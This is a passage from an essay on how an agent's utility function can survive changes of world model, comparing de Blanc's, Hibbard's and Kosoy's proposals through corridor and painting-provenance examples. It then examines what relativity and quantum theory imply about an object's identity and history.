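Separate draws are hard to justify. Nothing about the middle square changes between visits, so there is no reason to treat it as old square 2 on the first visit and old square 3 on the second. An agent that used separate draws could also increase its utility by repeatedly leaving and re-entering the same square. After ten visits, its utility would be 1 − 0.504¹⁰, or about 0.999.

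The agent can avoid this by drawing once and using the result for every walk. If it drew again for each walk, it could gain by walking the same route every day. Drawing only once amounts to being unsure which old square the middle square is.

However, both methods give weight to old histories that the old laws rule out. Under those laws, moving right from square 2 always leads to square 3, but in the history 2,2,2,2,2 the agent moves right twice and never leaves square 2. Of the four old histories in the table, only 2,3,2,3,2 is possible. If the agent discards the others, all three methods give the walk a utility of 1.

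That seems to favour the replay, but the replay ignores what the agent sees. Suppose the agent has its original goal of standing at the right end, starts at the left end and moves right three times. It can see that it is now on new square 4 and not at the end, but the replay puts it on old square 4, which is the end, so it has no reason to go further. If it steps right again and then back, the replay puts it on old square 3. New square 4 is then worth 1 on the way out and 0 on the way back, so the replay has turned a state-based goal into a history-based one.

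The agent could require K to be consistent with both the old laws and its actual signals. This works for the walk 2, 3, 2, 3, 2. But when the agent moves right three times from the left end and sees no end wall, no old history fits. Observations like this led it to give up the old model, so it has to allow some errors. De Blanc's criterion doesn't specify how to weigh those errors over a whole history, because it compares the models one step at a time. Comparing whole histories would also take a lot of computation, since two acts give 1,024 possible sequences over ten steps. The original method is also impractical for large models.

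These difficulties disappear if every new state belongs to exactly one old state and the two sets of laws agree. In a world without chance, all three translations are then the same. *Homomorphic Mappings for Value-Preserving State Aggregation in Markov Decision Processes*, a 2025 paper on simplifying decision problems, describes several guarantees of this kind for policies and state values. It notes that they require the simpler model to preserve the rewards and dynamics exactly, which is often too restrictive in practice. An agent in an ontological crisis has a further problem, because its new model doesn't yet have any rewards to preserve.

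### When the new model merges the original and the copy

The painting example shows how much a map between states can lose. Suppose a collector's old model has two states, "original" and "copy", which look the same. The collector can wait, which changes nothing, or use the machine, which turns an original into a copy and a copy into another copy. In the new model, both old states correspond to the same arrangement of atoms. For simplicity, let the machine finish within one step, so the new model has only this one state.

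Let p be the probability that φ gives to "original". The old model simulates the new one perfectly, so all the error comes from using the new model to simulate the old one:

- Waiting contributes −log p − log(1 − p).
- Using the machine contributes −2 log(1 − p).

The total is smallest when p is 1/4. If an original is worth 10 and a copy 4, the picture is now worth 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 4 = 5.5, whether or not anybody has used the machine.

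Dusting the picture also changes nothing. Adding it to both models as a third act raises the best p to 1/3 and the value of the picture to 6, but being able to dust a picture has no bearing on whether it is an original. The criterion measures how well one model simulates another, which is a poor guide to value when the new model has merged the states that the collector wants to tell apart.

A map between histories can do better, because a history includes what people did. It can map a history to "copy" if somebody used the machine and to "original" otherwise. This resembles the replay, which works better for origins than for squares because an object's origin depends on past events. Replaying only the collector's own acts would not be enough, since somebody else could have used the machine. The collector has to be able to recognise a swap when the new model describes it in terms of atoms.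 The one-bit record for "the artist's own canvas" can then be kept alongside the new model, as it was alongside the old one.

Such records can cause trouble when the model changes. Suppose the agent in the corridor remembers only that it once visited old square 3. It may have got there by moving right twice from the left end, which would have taken it to new square 3, or by moving left once from the right end, which would have taken it to new square 4. The agent could work out which from a log of its acts and signals, but not from the single bit it kept. The smallest sufficient record depends on the world model, so an agent that expects to change its model has a reason to remember more.

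### Steps of different length

De Blanc leaves several questions open, including how to translate between models with steps of different length. The change is fairly easy to handle for predictions. If the new steps are half as long, the agent can compare one old step with two new steps under the same act:

φ⁻¹ T₀ˣ φ ≈ T₁ˣ T₁ˣ

If acts take varying amounts of time, the agent can use a semi-Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each combination of end state and duration.

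The utility function must also be adjusted. If it gave one point for each day the picture hung on the wall, it should now give half a point for each half-day. If it also multiplied later points by γ for each day of delay, it should now multiply them by √γ for each half-day. Separate draws have another disadvantage in the walk. If each visit to the middle square lasts two of the new steps and the agent draws at every step, the utility rises from 0.746 to 1 − 0.504⁴, or about 0.935, even though the agent has done nothing different. With a single draw, the utility is still 0.496.

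Shorter steps also allow more to happen within an old one. The agent could get a history of the old length by keeping every second state of the new history. But if the machine burns the original and finishes the copy between two of the kept states, there is a picture on the wall in every state of the shortened history. A collector who cares about origins has to check everything that happened within each old step and decide whether it amounted to a swap.

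### Matching a description to a learned model

In Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), the designers instead describe in advance what they want the agent to value. The agent learns a model of its environment from its observations and actions. After a set number of steps, it adopts a utility function based on whatever part of the model fits the description. In one example, the agent's utility is 1 when John Smith is healthy and 0 otherwise, so it has to find parts of its model that correspond to John Smith and to his health.

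The agent thus values a variable in its model, not its sensor readings. Hibbard proves that an agent in a simple example will not manipulate its own observations. This agent behaves like the one that chose the original painting over the copy, even though a machine would later make the two outcomes look the same.

Formally, Hibbard's utility function depends on the history of observations and acts, because the agent uses that history to infer the variables in its model. The description could also be about the past, such as "the canvas on the wall is the one the artist worked on". The agent would then look in its model for an artist, a canvas and a continuous path from the studio to the wall.

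For the walk in the corridor, the result depends on how the designers describe old square 3. If they describe it as the third square from the left, it matches the middle square of the new corridor, and the walk has a utility of 1. If they describe it as the square next to the right end, it matches new square 4, which the agent never visits, so the utility is 0. Matching therefore relies on the designers' choice of description instead of φ's probabilities. That may be an improvement, because designers who know why old square 3 mattered can choose a description that expresses the reason.

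The approach fails if nothing in the learned model fits the description. Hibbard acknowledges this and says the description amounts to an assumption about the environment. As *abstraction as a generalization of algorithmic markov* points out, an agent plans using its own internal representations, so its designers need to know how these correspond to human concepts such as tables and strawberries. A model could predict the world well without having a separate part for John Smith.

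Provenance is particularly hard to translate into a new model, because a model learned only by predicting observations need not distinguish an original painting from an undetectable copy. The phrase "the artist's own canvas" might then correspond to nothing in the model, or only to a certificate of authenticity.

### Keeping the utility function in its original terms

Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher in the mathematical theory of AI alignment, suggests leaving the utility function in the ontology it was defined in, which Kosoy calls macroscopic. This ontology might contain people and paintings but no atoms. When the agent learns about atoms, it uses them to explain how the macroscopic world changes, and its finer model can have as many states as it needs. The utility function still applies only to the macroscopic description.

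Kosoy has also sketched a more formal version, using a model called an ontology chain. A map connects the states of a larger physical model to the states of the ontology, and the transition probabilities of the two models must be compatible. One physical state can correspond to several states of the ontology, one for the viewpoint of each agent it contains. The sketch also describes agents by their memories rather than by everything they have observed, which allows for agents that don't fully trust what they remember.

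This approach suits Helen because a copy with lead white is still a copy. Her old utility function applies unchanged to the new histories, as long as each has a macroscopic description.

The corridor is harder, because the agent has to explain five squares using only four. It could suppose that old square 2 has two parts, one of which is the middle square. The walk then never reaches old square 3 and has a utility of 0. Or it could suppose that old square 3 has two parts, which makes the utility 1. Under the first hypothesis, the agent would have to drop the old law that a step right from square 2 always leads to square 3. Under the second, it would have to drop the matching law for steps left from square 3. If it gives each hypothesis a probability of one half, the expected utility is 0.5. That is very close to the result of a single draw, and it gives that method a justification, because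 the agent is unsure which hypothesis is true but the answer doesn't change between visits.

But no observation could distinguish the two hypotheses, because they describe the same five squares under different names. Kosoy discusses this kind of uncertainty in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. An agent can reasonably care about things it doesn't perceive, such as whether a donation saved a stranger's life in another country, because somebody could in principle find out. But in one of the essay's examples, two hypotheses predict exactly the same observations and recommend different acts, so the agent can never learn which act is better. Kosoy compares this to valuing a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to how the world behaves.

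In that essay, Kosoy's remedy is to assign rewards to what she calls instrumental states. Two states of a model count as the same instrumental state if they lead to the same probabilities of observations whatever the agent does. Such a reward applies in every ontology, so it never needs translating. Kosoy also proves that for every such reward, the agent can run an experiment that is certain to end and gives an estimate of the reward that is correct on average.

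This doesn't automatically determine how the agent should use a reward from an old model. None of the five new squares is the same instrumental state as any of the four old ones. Even the right ends differ, because the left end is three steps away in the old model and four in the new one. So the agent has to extend the old reward to states it didn't cover. Kosoy sees no reason why de Blanc's method should produce a reward of the required kind. One alternative, which the essay leaves for future work, is to choose the extension with the shortest computer program.

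A reward defined on instrumental states also cannot depend on an object's provenance, because an original and a perfect copy lead to the same observations whatever anyone does. *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* allows a wider class of rewards that also depend on what the agent has observed and done so far. A collector could then value the copy less if they had watched the machine burn the original, but not if they had slept through the night. These rewards have two drawbacks. An agent that forgets part of its history may never be able to estimate its reward again, and every behaviour is optimal for some reward of this kind.

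Kosoy's two proposals differ in that a macroscopic utility function can rank a copy of the painting below the original even when nobody can detect the difference, while a reward on instrumental states cannot. Restricting rewards to instrumental states makes sense for someone who wants to prove that an agent will learn to do well. That goal is a weaker reason to stop caring about where a painting came from, since a preference can be well defined even if it can't be tested.

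A later theory, presented in Kosoy and Appel's *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*, instead keeps the computational part of the ontology fixed. Each hypothesis covers both computations and physical states, and different hypotheses may describe the physical states in different terms. A mathematical operation called the bridge transform then determines, roughly, which computations the universe runs. An agent that values only computations can therefore keep its values when its model of physics changes. This might work for someone who cares about what the painter was thinking, if thoughts are computations, but it is less clear how it would help someone who cares which canvas the painter touched.

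Abram Demski, who defends attaching values to propositions, doubts that people have a fixed macroscopic ontology to keep. People switch between ways of describing the world, and Demski thinks reconciling the values they express in each may take endless philosophical work. A family might see a house as both an investment and the place where their grandmother lived, and have no settled way to combine the two. Kosoy replies that a theory of ideal agents needn't explain this. People's preferences are only partly coherent and change over time, so a machine that serves them would have to learn how they change.

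That is a reasonable division of labour, but it leaves much of the problem of provenance unsolved, because the preferences belong to people. A collector who has always wanted a picture "by the artist" may learn that assistants painted the sky. Even when the macroscopic history is clear, down to who held which brush, the collector still has to decide whether the picture counts as the artist's.

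## What physics leaves of the history of an object

Valuing an object for its provenance makes sense only if there is an answer, at least in principle, to which later object is the same as an earlier one. Even a collector who knows who painted every painting has to assume that the canvas on the wall today is the one that left the studio. Identifying the same painting over time is easy in a model whose basic objects are paintings. It is harder when the model divides paintings into parts, and harder still in relativity and quantum theory.

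### How much of a painting can change

In an ancient puzzle, people keep the ship of Theseus in a temple and replace its parts as they decay, until none of the old ones remain. The question is whether it is still the same ship. *Seeing a Work of Art Indirectly* (Bertamini and Blakemore, 2019) connects this question to what makes a painting authentic. Thomas Hobbes made the puzzle harder by supposing that somebody builds a second ship from the old planks.

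Restorers replace parts of paintings, as the temple's carpenters replaced parts of the ship. Suppose a picture has 100 equal parts, and a collector values the untouched original at 10 and a copy at 4. The collector might care about material and value the picture at 4 + 6r, where r is the share of the artist's own parts that remain. Or the collector might think that a picture remains the original as long as restorers never replace more than five parts in a year.

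| What happens | Artist's parts in the result | Value if material counts | Value if gradual repair preserves the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restorers replace one part a year for 40 years | 60% | 7.6 | 10 |
| Restorers replace one part a year for 100 years | 0% | 4 | 10 |
| Restorers replace 40 parts in a week | 60% | 7.6 | 4 |
| A machine replaces every part in a night | 0% | 4 | 4 |
| Somebody reassembles the 100 discarded parts | 100% | 10 | 4 |

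The utility function therefore has to specify how much replacement matters and how gradual it must be. A sharp limit on total replacement would be odd, because if the picture stopped being the original at the fifty-first repair, that repair would lower utility by 6 points after the first fifty had no effect. Counting the share of original material that remains avoids this jump, but it makes being the original a matter of degree.

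A limit on how fast an object may change needs a fixed unit of time. A machine that swapped a picture atom by atom over one night would change very little in any one second. If the rule allowed a small change per step, and the model's steps were short enough, the whole swap would count as gradual repair.

The arrangement of the parts matters too. Bertamini and Blakemore mention the philosopher Jesse Prinz's suggestion that if the *Mona Lisa* burned, people might rather see its ashes than a copy. A rule that counted only material would go further, making the ashes almost as valuable as the painting, except for the material lost as smoke.

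The two rules also need different records. For the gradual rule, the collector only needs to know whether restorers have ever exceeded the limit and how many parts they have replaced in the past year. For the material rule, the collector may need 100 bits, one to record whether each part is original, because replacing a part that has already been replaced removes none of the artist's work.

With a full list of the repairs, we would know everything that happened to the picture, so more physics would not settle which rule is right. Someone who wants a surface the artist touched has a reason to judge by how much of the original material remains, while someone who values the picture as a thing that generations have looked after may prefer the rule that allows gradual replacement.

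### Events that share a moment

The first half of *Quantum Pasts and the Utility of History*, a 1997 talk by the physicist James Hartle, includes a reminder about classical physics. Hartle notes that its most accurate descriptions are of points and paths in four-dimensional spacetime, while the division into past, present and future belongs to our experience. In special relativity, observers who move relative to each other disagree about which distant events happen at the same time. At low speeds, the disagreement is approximately

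vx/c²

where v is their relative speed, x is the distance to the event along the direction of motion, and c is the speed of light. The Andromeda galaxy is about 2.5 million light years away. If one visitor to a gallery stands still and another walks towards Andromeda at 1.5 metres per second, they disagree by about 4.6 days about what is happening there now.

All observers put two events in the same order if light, or anything slower, could travel from the first to the second. A painting's completion can affect its later burning, so all observers put the completion before the fire. They also agree on how many days a clock hanging next to the painting would count between the two events.

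The phrase "the current state of the world" therefore has no unique meaning, although all observers agree on which events happen and on their causal order. This is awkward for utility functions over present states. Suppose a utility function gives points for the time during which at least one original painting exists somewhere in the universe. The last one on Earth burns. For the visitor standing still, an artist in Andromeda finishes another two days later, so the universe has no originals for two days. For the walking visitor, who is equally correct, the artist finished the new painting 2.6 days before the fire, so there was no gap.

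Equality raises the same difficulty. An egalitarian who wants Xenia and Yusuf to be equally well off at each moment has to know which moments of their lives to compare, and if they live in different galaxies, that depends on the observer. Comparing their whole lives avoids this problem, because all observers agree on what each life contains.

Utilities over histories also need some revision, because a history can no longer be a single sequence of states of the whole world. Different observers divide the same events into different sequences, and a function over histories must give all these sequences the same value. It can count the days that the artist's canvas hangs on a wall, as measured by a clock on the same wall, because all observers agree on that number. Observers can disagree about whether there was ever a moment without an original, so the function can't depend on that.

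One could restore a unique present by choosing a standard of rest, such as the one in which the cosmic background radiation looks most nearly the same in every direction. This would make the points for originals well defined, but someone who wants there to be paintings has no obvious reason to care about that radiation.

The argument from screening off also doesn't settle which slice of spacetime counts as the present. Many slices pass through the gallery this morning, and a complete description of any of them screens off what lies before it from what lies after. The conclusion that value depends only on the present microstate is therefore incomplete until someone picks a slice. A function could give every slice of the same history the same value, but it would then effectively be a utility function over histories.

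This makes no practical difference on Earth. Passengers on two airliners flying in opposite directions disagree by less than a ten-millionth of a second about when events on the far side of the planet happen.

### Electrons without a past of their own

Quantum theory threatens the assumption that one can follow an object, at least for very small objects. A particle's wave function gives an amplitude, which may be negative or complex, for each place where the particle might turn up. The probability is the square of the amplitude's size. For two electrons, one at the South Pole and one at the North Pole, the joint state is

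ψ(1, 2) = (1/√2) × [S(1)N(2) − N(1)S(2)]

where S and N are the wave functions at the two poles. Swapping the labels 1 and 2 changes only the overall sign, which has no observable effect. Photons have a plus in place of the minus, so swapping the labels changes nothing at all.

Each label belongs equally to both poles. On the Received View, the labels refer to particles, so there is no fact about which electron is at the South Pole, and electrons have no identity. Dieks (2021), in *Identical Particles in Quantum Mechanics*, argues that the labels are only mathematical and that we should identify an electron by its state, so the electron at the South Pole is the one in state S. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory*, physics alone does not settle whether particles are individuals.

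For provenance, it matters more whether we can say which later electron is which earlier one. Suppose two electrons with the same spin meet at a device that splits each wave in half:

left → (L′ + R′)/√2
right → (L′ − R′)/√2

Here L′ and R′ are the two exits. One electron can arrive at each exit in two ways. If the electron from the left goes to L′ and the other to R′, the amplitude is (1/√2) × (−1/√2) = −½. If they go the other way round, it is ½. If exactly one of these had happened, the probability of finding one electron at each exit would be ¼ + ¼ = ½. But for identical electrons we have to subtract one amplitude from the other before squaring, which gives a probability of 1. Both routes contribute to the result, so there is no fact about which side the electron at L′ came from. For photons the amplitudes add up to zero, so both photons leave by the same exit. Hong, Ou and Mandel demonstrated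 this kind of interference in 1987.

Overlap doesn't always destroy identity. Dieks considers a version with two electrons of opposite spin. Each electron still has a state of its own, as some measurements could confirm, even though measurements at the two exits suggest that the electrons have lost their individuality. In Dieks's view, identity is really lost when an interaction leaves the pair in a joint state that can't be divided into one state for each particle. Identity can also last a long time. In the 1980s, Hans Dehmelt and colleagues kept a single positron in a trap for three months and named it Priscilla.

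Dieks borrows Erwin Schrödinger's comparison of such particles to money in a bank. If you pay a one-euro coin into an account containing 100 euros, the balance becomes 101, but none of those euros is the one you paid in. A historical theory of property can accept this, because it depends on how people came by their money and not on which notes or coins they hold. A painting's history can similarly consist of what happened to the painting, without a separate history for every particle in it.

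Some of an object's particles are easier to follow than others. Dieks notes that physicists treat identical particles as following separate paths when their wave packets are small compared with the distances between them. A rough guide to a packet's size at temperature T is the thermal wavelength, h/√(2πmkT), where m is the particle's mass and h and k are the Planck and Boltzmann constants. At room temperature, this is about 7 trillionths of a metre for a lead atom, far less than the distance between neighbouring atoms in a pigment. For an electron, it is about 4 billionths of a metre, many times that distance. So a collector who measures the share of original material can count lead atoms fairly safely, but the share of original electrons probably has no definite value.

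### Which histories have probabilities

Even a single particle may lack a definite path. In the double-slit experiment, a particle can reach a point on a screen through either of two slits. If the amplitudes for the two routes are a and b, the probability of arriving there is

|a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + interference

If a particle's two possible routes through a pair of slits interfere at a point on the screen, the probabilities of the routes don't add up to the probability that the particle lands there. The history "it went through the first slit and landed here" then has no consistent probability.

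Robert Griffiths proposed a general way of handling such cases in 1984, and Roland Omnès, Murray Gell-Mann and James Hartle developed it further. In the decoherent histories approach, a history is a series of answers to questions at different times, such as "is the canvas in this room?" To find its probability, one starts with the initial quantum state, keeps only the part that fits the first answer, lets that part evolve until the next question, and so on. The result is a vector, |h⟩, and its squared length is the probability of history h. For any two different histories g and h in a set, the approach requires

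⟨g|h⟩ ≈ 0

which means that their vectors are at right angles. As in Pythagoras's theorem, the squared lengths then add up correctly. Physicists say that such a set decoheres.

A set has to be coarse enough for this to happen. According to *Classical Physics and Hamiltonian Quantum Mechanics as Relics of the Big Bang* (2021), a completely fine-grained description of the everyday world would not decohere. In quantum theory, adding detail to a history can leave it without a probability, which never happens in classical physics.

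Large objects have definite paths because their surroundings continually record their positions. Hartle gives the example of a dust grain a millimetre across, deep in intergalactic space. About 10¹¹ photons of background radiation bounce off it every second. If the grain is in a superposition of two positions a millimetre apart, the scattered light distinguishes them in about a nanosecond. A painting in a gallery is in much brighter light, and air molecules hit it as well.

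Hartle (2008), in *The quasiclassical realms of this quantum universe*, derives a rough formula for the time this takes in a simple model:

t ≈ ħ²/(2MγkTΔ²)

Here ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π, M is the object's mass, γ measures how strongly it interacts with its surroundings, T is their temperature, and Δ is the smallest difference in position that the histories record. Recording positions to a millionth of a millimetre instead of a millimetre makes the time 10¹² times longer.

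The interactions that make positions decohere also push the object around. Hartle explains that a predictable path therefore requires enough inertia to resist the pushes. A canvas has enough, but a single atom or electron may have no definite path, or one that its neighbours constantly disturb. For Hartle, saying that the Moon follows an orbit means that coarse histories obeying Newton's laws have a high probability and others almost none. "The canvas hung in this room all week" can be true in the same sense, even if no such statement is true of the individual electrons in the paint.

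### Rival pasts

More than one set of histories can decohere, and some of these sets cannot be combined. Halliwell, in *Some Recent Developments in the Decoherent Histories Approach to Quantum Theory*, gives an example from Omnès. An atom emits a particle as a wave that spreads equally in all directions, and a detector later clicks. In one set of histories, the particle was almost certainly on the straight line between the atom and the detector shortly before the click. In another, it was certainly still a wave spreading in all directions. Each set gives consistent probabilities, but a set containing both descriptions would not decohere.

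A painting's past can also depend on which set of histories is used to describe it. Suppose a radioactive atom would have set off the copying machine if it had decayed overnight, and in the morning the collector finds that the machine never ran. One set of histories gives a probability close to 1 that the canvas hung on the wall all night. Another gives a probability of 1 that the gallery was in a superposition of "burnt" and "unburnt" at midnight. Hartle makes the same point about Schrödinger's cat. A collector who gives 10 points to histories in which the canvas hung there all night can't apply that rule to the second set, because those histories don't specify whether the canvas was on the wall at midnight.

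Griffiths's rule is to reason within one set at a time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics* adds that no set is the true one, though some are more useful for answering particular questions. Dowker and Kent, however, conclude in *On the Consistent Histories Approach to Quantum Mechanics* that quantum theory needs a further principle for selecting a set. They showed that a set can describe familiar behaviour up to some moment and quite different behaviour afterwards. According to *Incompatible Multiple Consistent Sets of Histories and Measures of Quantumness* (2017), defenders usually reply that the approach gives probabilities within each set but does not specify which set, if any, is realised.

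That reply is consistent, but it gives up the idea that there is one true past. This matters less to collectors than it may seem because, as Hartle points out, people who describe the past using everyday quantities reach compatible conclusions. Their histories are all coarser versions of the same detailed set of histories. A collector, a forger and a court can therefore disagree about the evidence while talking about the same past.

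### A fire that leaves no trace

Decoherence also restricts when the fire can leave no trace. In *Alternative Decohering Histories in Quantum Mechanics*, Gell-Mann and Hartle (1990) show that if the universe began in a pure state (one that leaves out no information), the histories in a fully decohering set always leave something at the end that distinguishes them. They call this a generalised record. So if such a set includes a night with a fire and a night without one, something about the next morning must depend on whether there was a fire.

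Physicists can undo such a difference for very small systems, for example by splitting a beam of atoms in two according to spin and then recombining the beams. Hartle explains that histories which include both the path an atom took and its spin after the beams recombine may not decohere. If they don't, they have no probabilities at all, so the path is not merely uncertain. A machine that removed every difference between the two nights would have to do the same to a whole gallery. On this approach, there would then be no fact about the fire for the collector to care about.

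A fire can leave a trace that nobody can ever detect. Light from the flames could leave through a window and travel into space, where no one can catch up with it. Because that trace exists, a history that includes the fire can still have a probability, even if no laboratory on Earth could tell the copy from the original. Someone can therefore still prefer an original to a copy that nobody will ever expose, which is the case that matters most for provenance.

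The result depends on a pure initial state and on the decoherent histories approach. In David Bohm's version of quantum theory, for example, particles always have definite positions, so each has a definite path whether or not anyone can discover it.

Even when a trace exists, the present state alone may not be enough to interpret it. In textbook mechanics, a function of the present microstate could in principle recover a painting's origin by running the laws backwards. Hartle shows that in his quantum theory, one can calculate the probabilities of future events from the present quantum state, but those of past events generally depend on the initial state of the universe as well. The function would then need that initial state as a further input to recover the painting's origin.

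### Whether values should answer to physics

One conclusion is that people should state their values in terms of objects rather than physics. The canvas has a usable history in all three refinements, and learning about electrons gives its owner no reason to value it differently. A goal that refers to atoms, like the temperature goal in de Blanc's example, can lose its meaning when a new model doesn't include them, even though the room is as warm as before. An agent that plans in terms of rooms and days can also keep the idea of a shared present despite relativity, because on Earth the idea almost never causes mistakes.

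The opposite conclusion is that a value needs revision if its terms don't refer to anything in the best available theory. Suppose someone treasures a letter because it contains the electrons that were in the ink when a famous poet wrote it. If there is no fact about where those electrons are now, nothing could satisfy or frustrate this preference. It differs from a preference for an original that nobody can tell from a copy, because there is a fact about which object is the original, even though nobody can discover it. Some people in the experiments on copies may be in a similar position to the person with the letter, if they want an essence that passed from the artist into the canvas.

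Values stated in everyday terms can still depend on physical assumptions or unclear concepts. "There should always be an original painting somewhere" assumes a present that the whole universe shares, and "the same ship" was unclear long before anyone knew about electrons. But a term doesn't have to appear in the fundamental theory to be usable. Quantum theory, for example, has coarse histories in which a canvas goes from a studio to a wall, even though canvases are not among its basic objects.

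A better test is whether the new theory supports a description that can serve the same purpose as the old term. "The artist's canvas" passes this test for anyone who has decided how much restoration to allow, but "the artist's electrons" does not. "Now" passes within a city but fails between galaxies, so someone whose goals concern only a city can keep using it, while the designer of an agent meant to act across a galaxy should probably avoid goals that depend on it.

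When a term fails the test, physics doesn't determine what should replace it. The owner of the letter could care instead about the atomic nuclei in the ink, which are much easier to follow, or about the sheet of paper the poet wrote on. The owner might also decide that the electrons had only been a way of describing an attachment to the letter, in which case the letter is worth as much as before.
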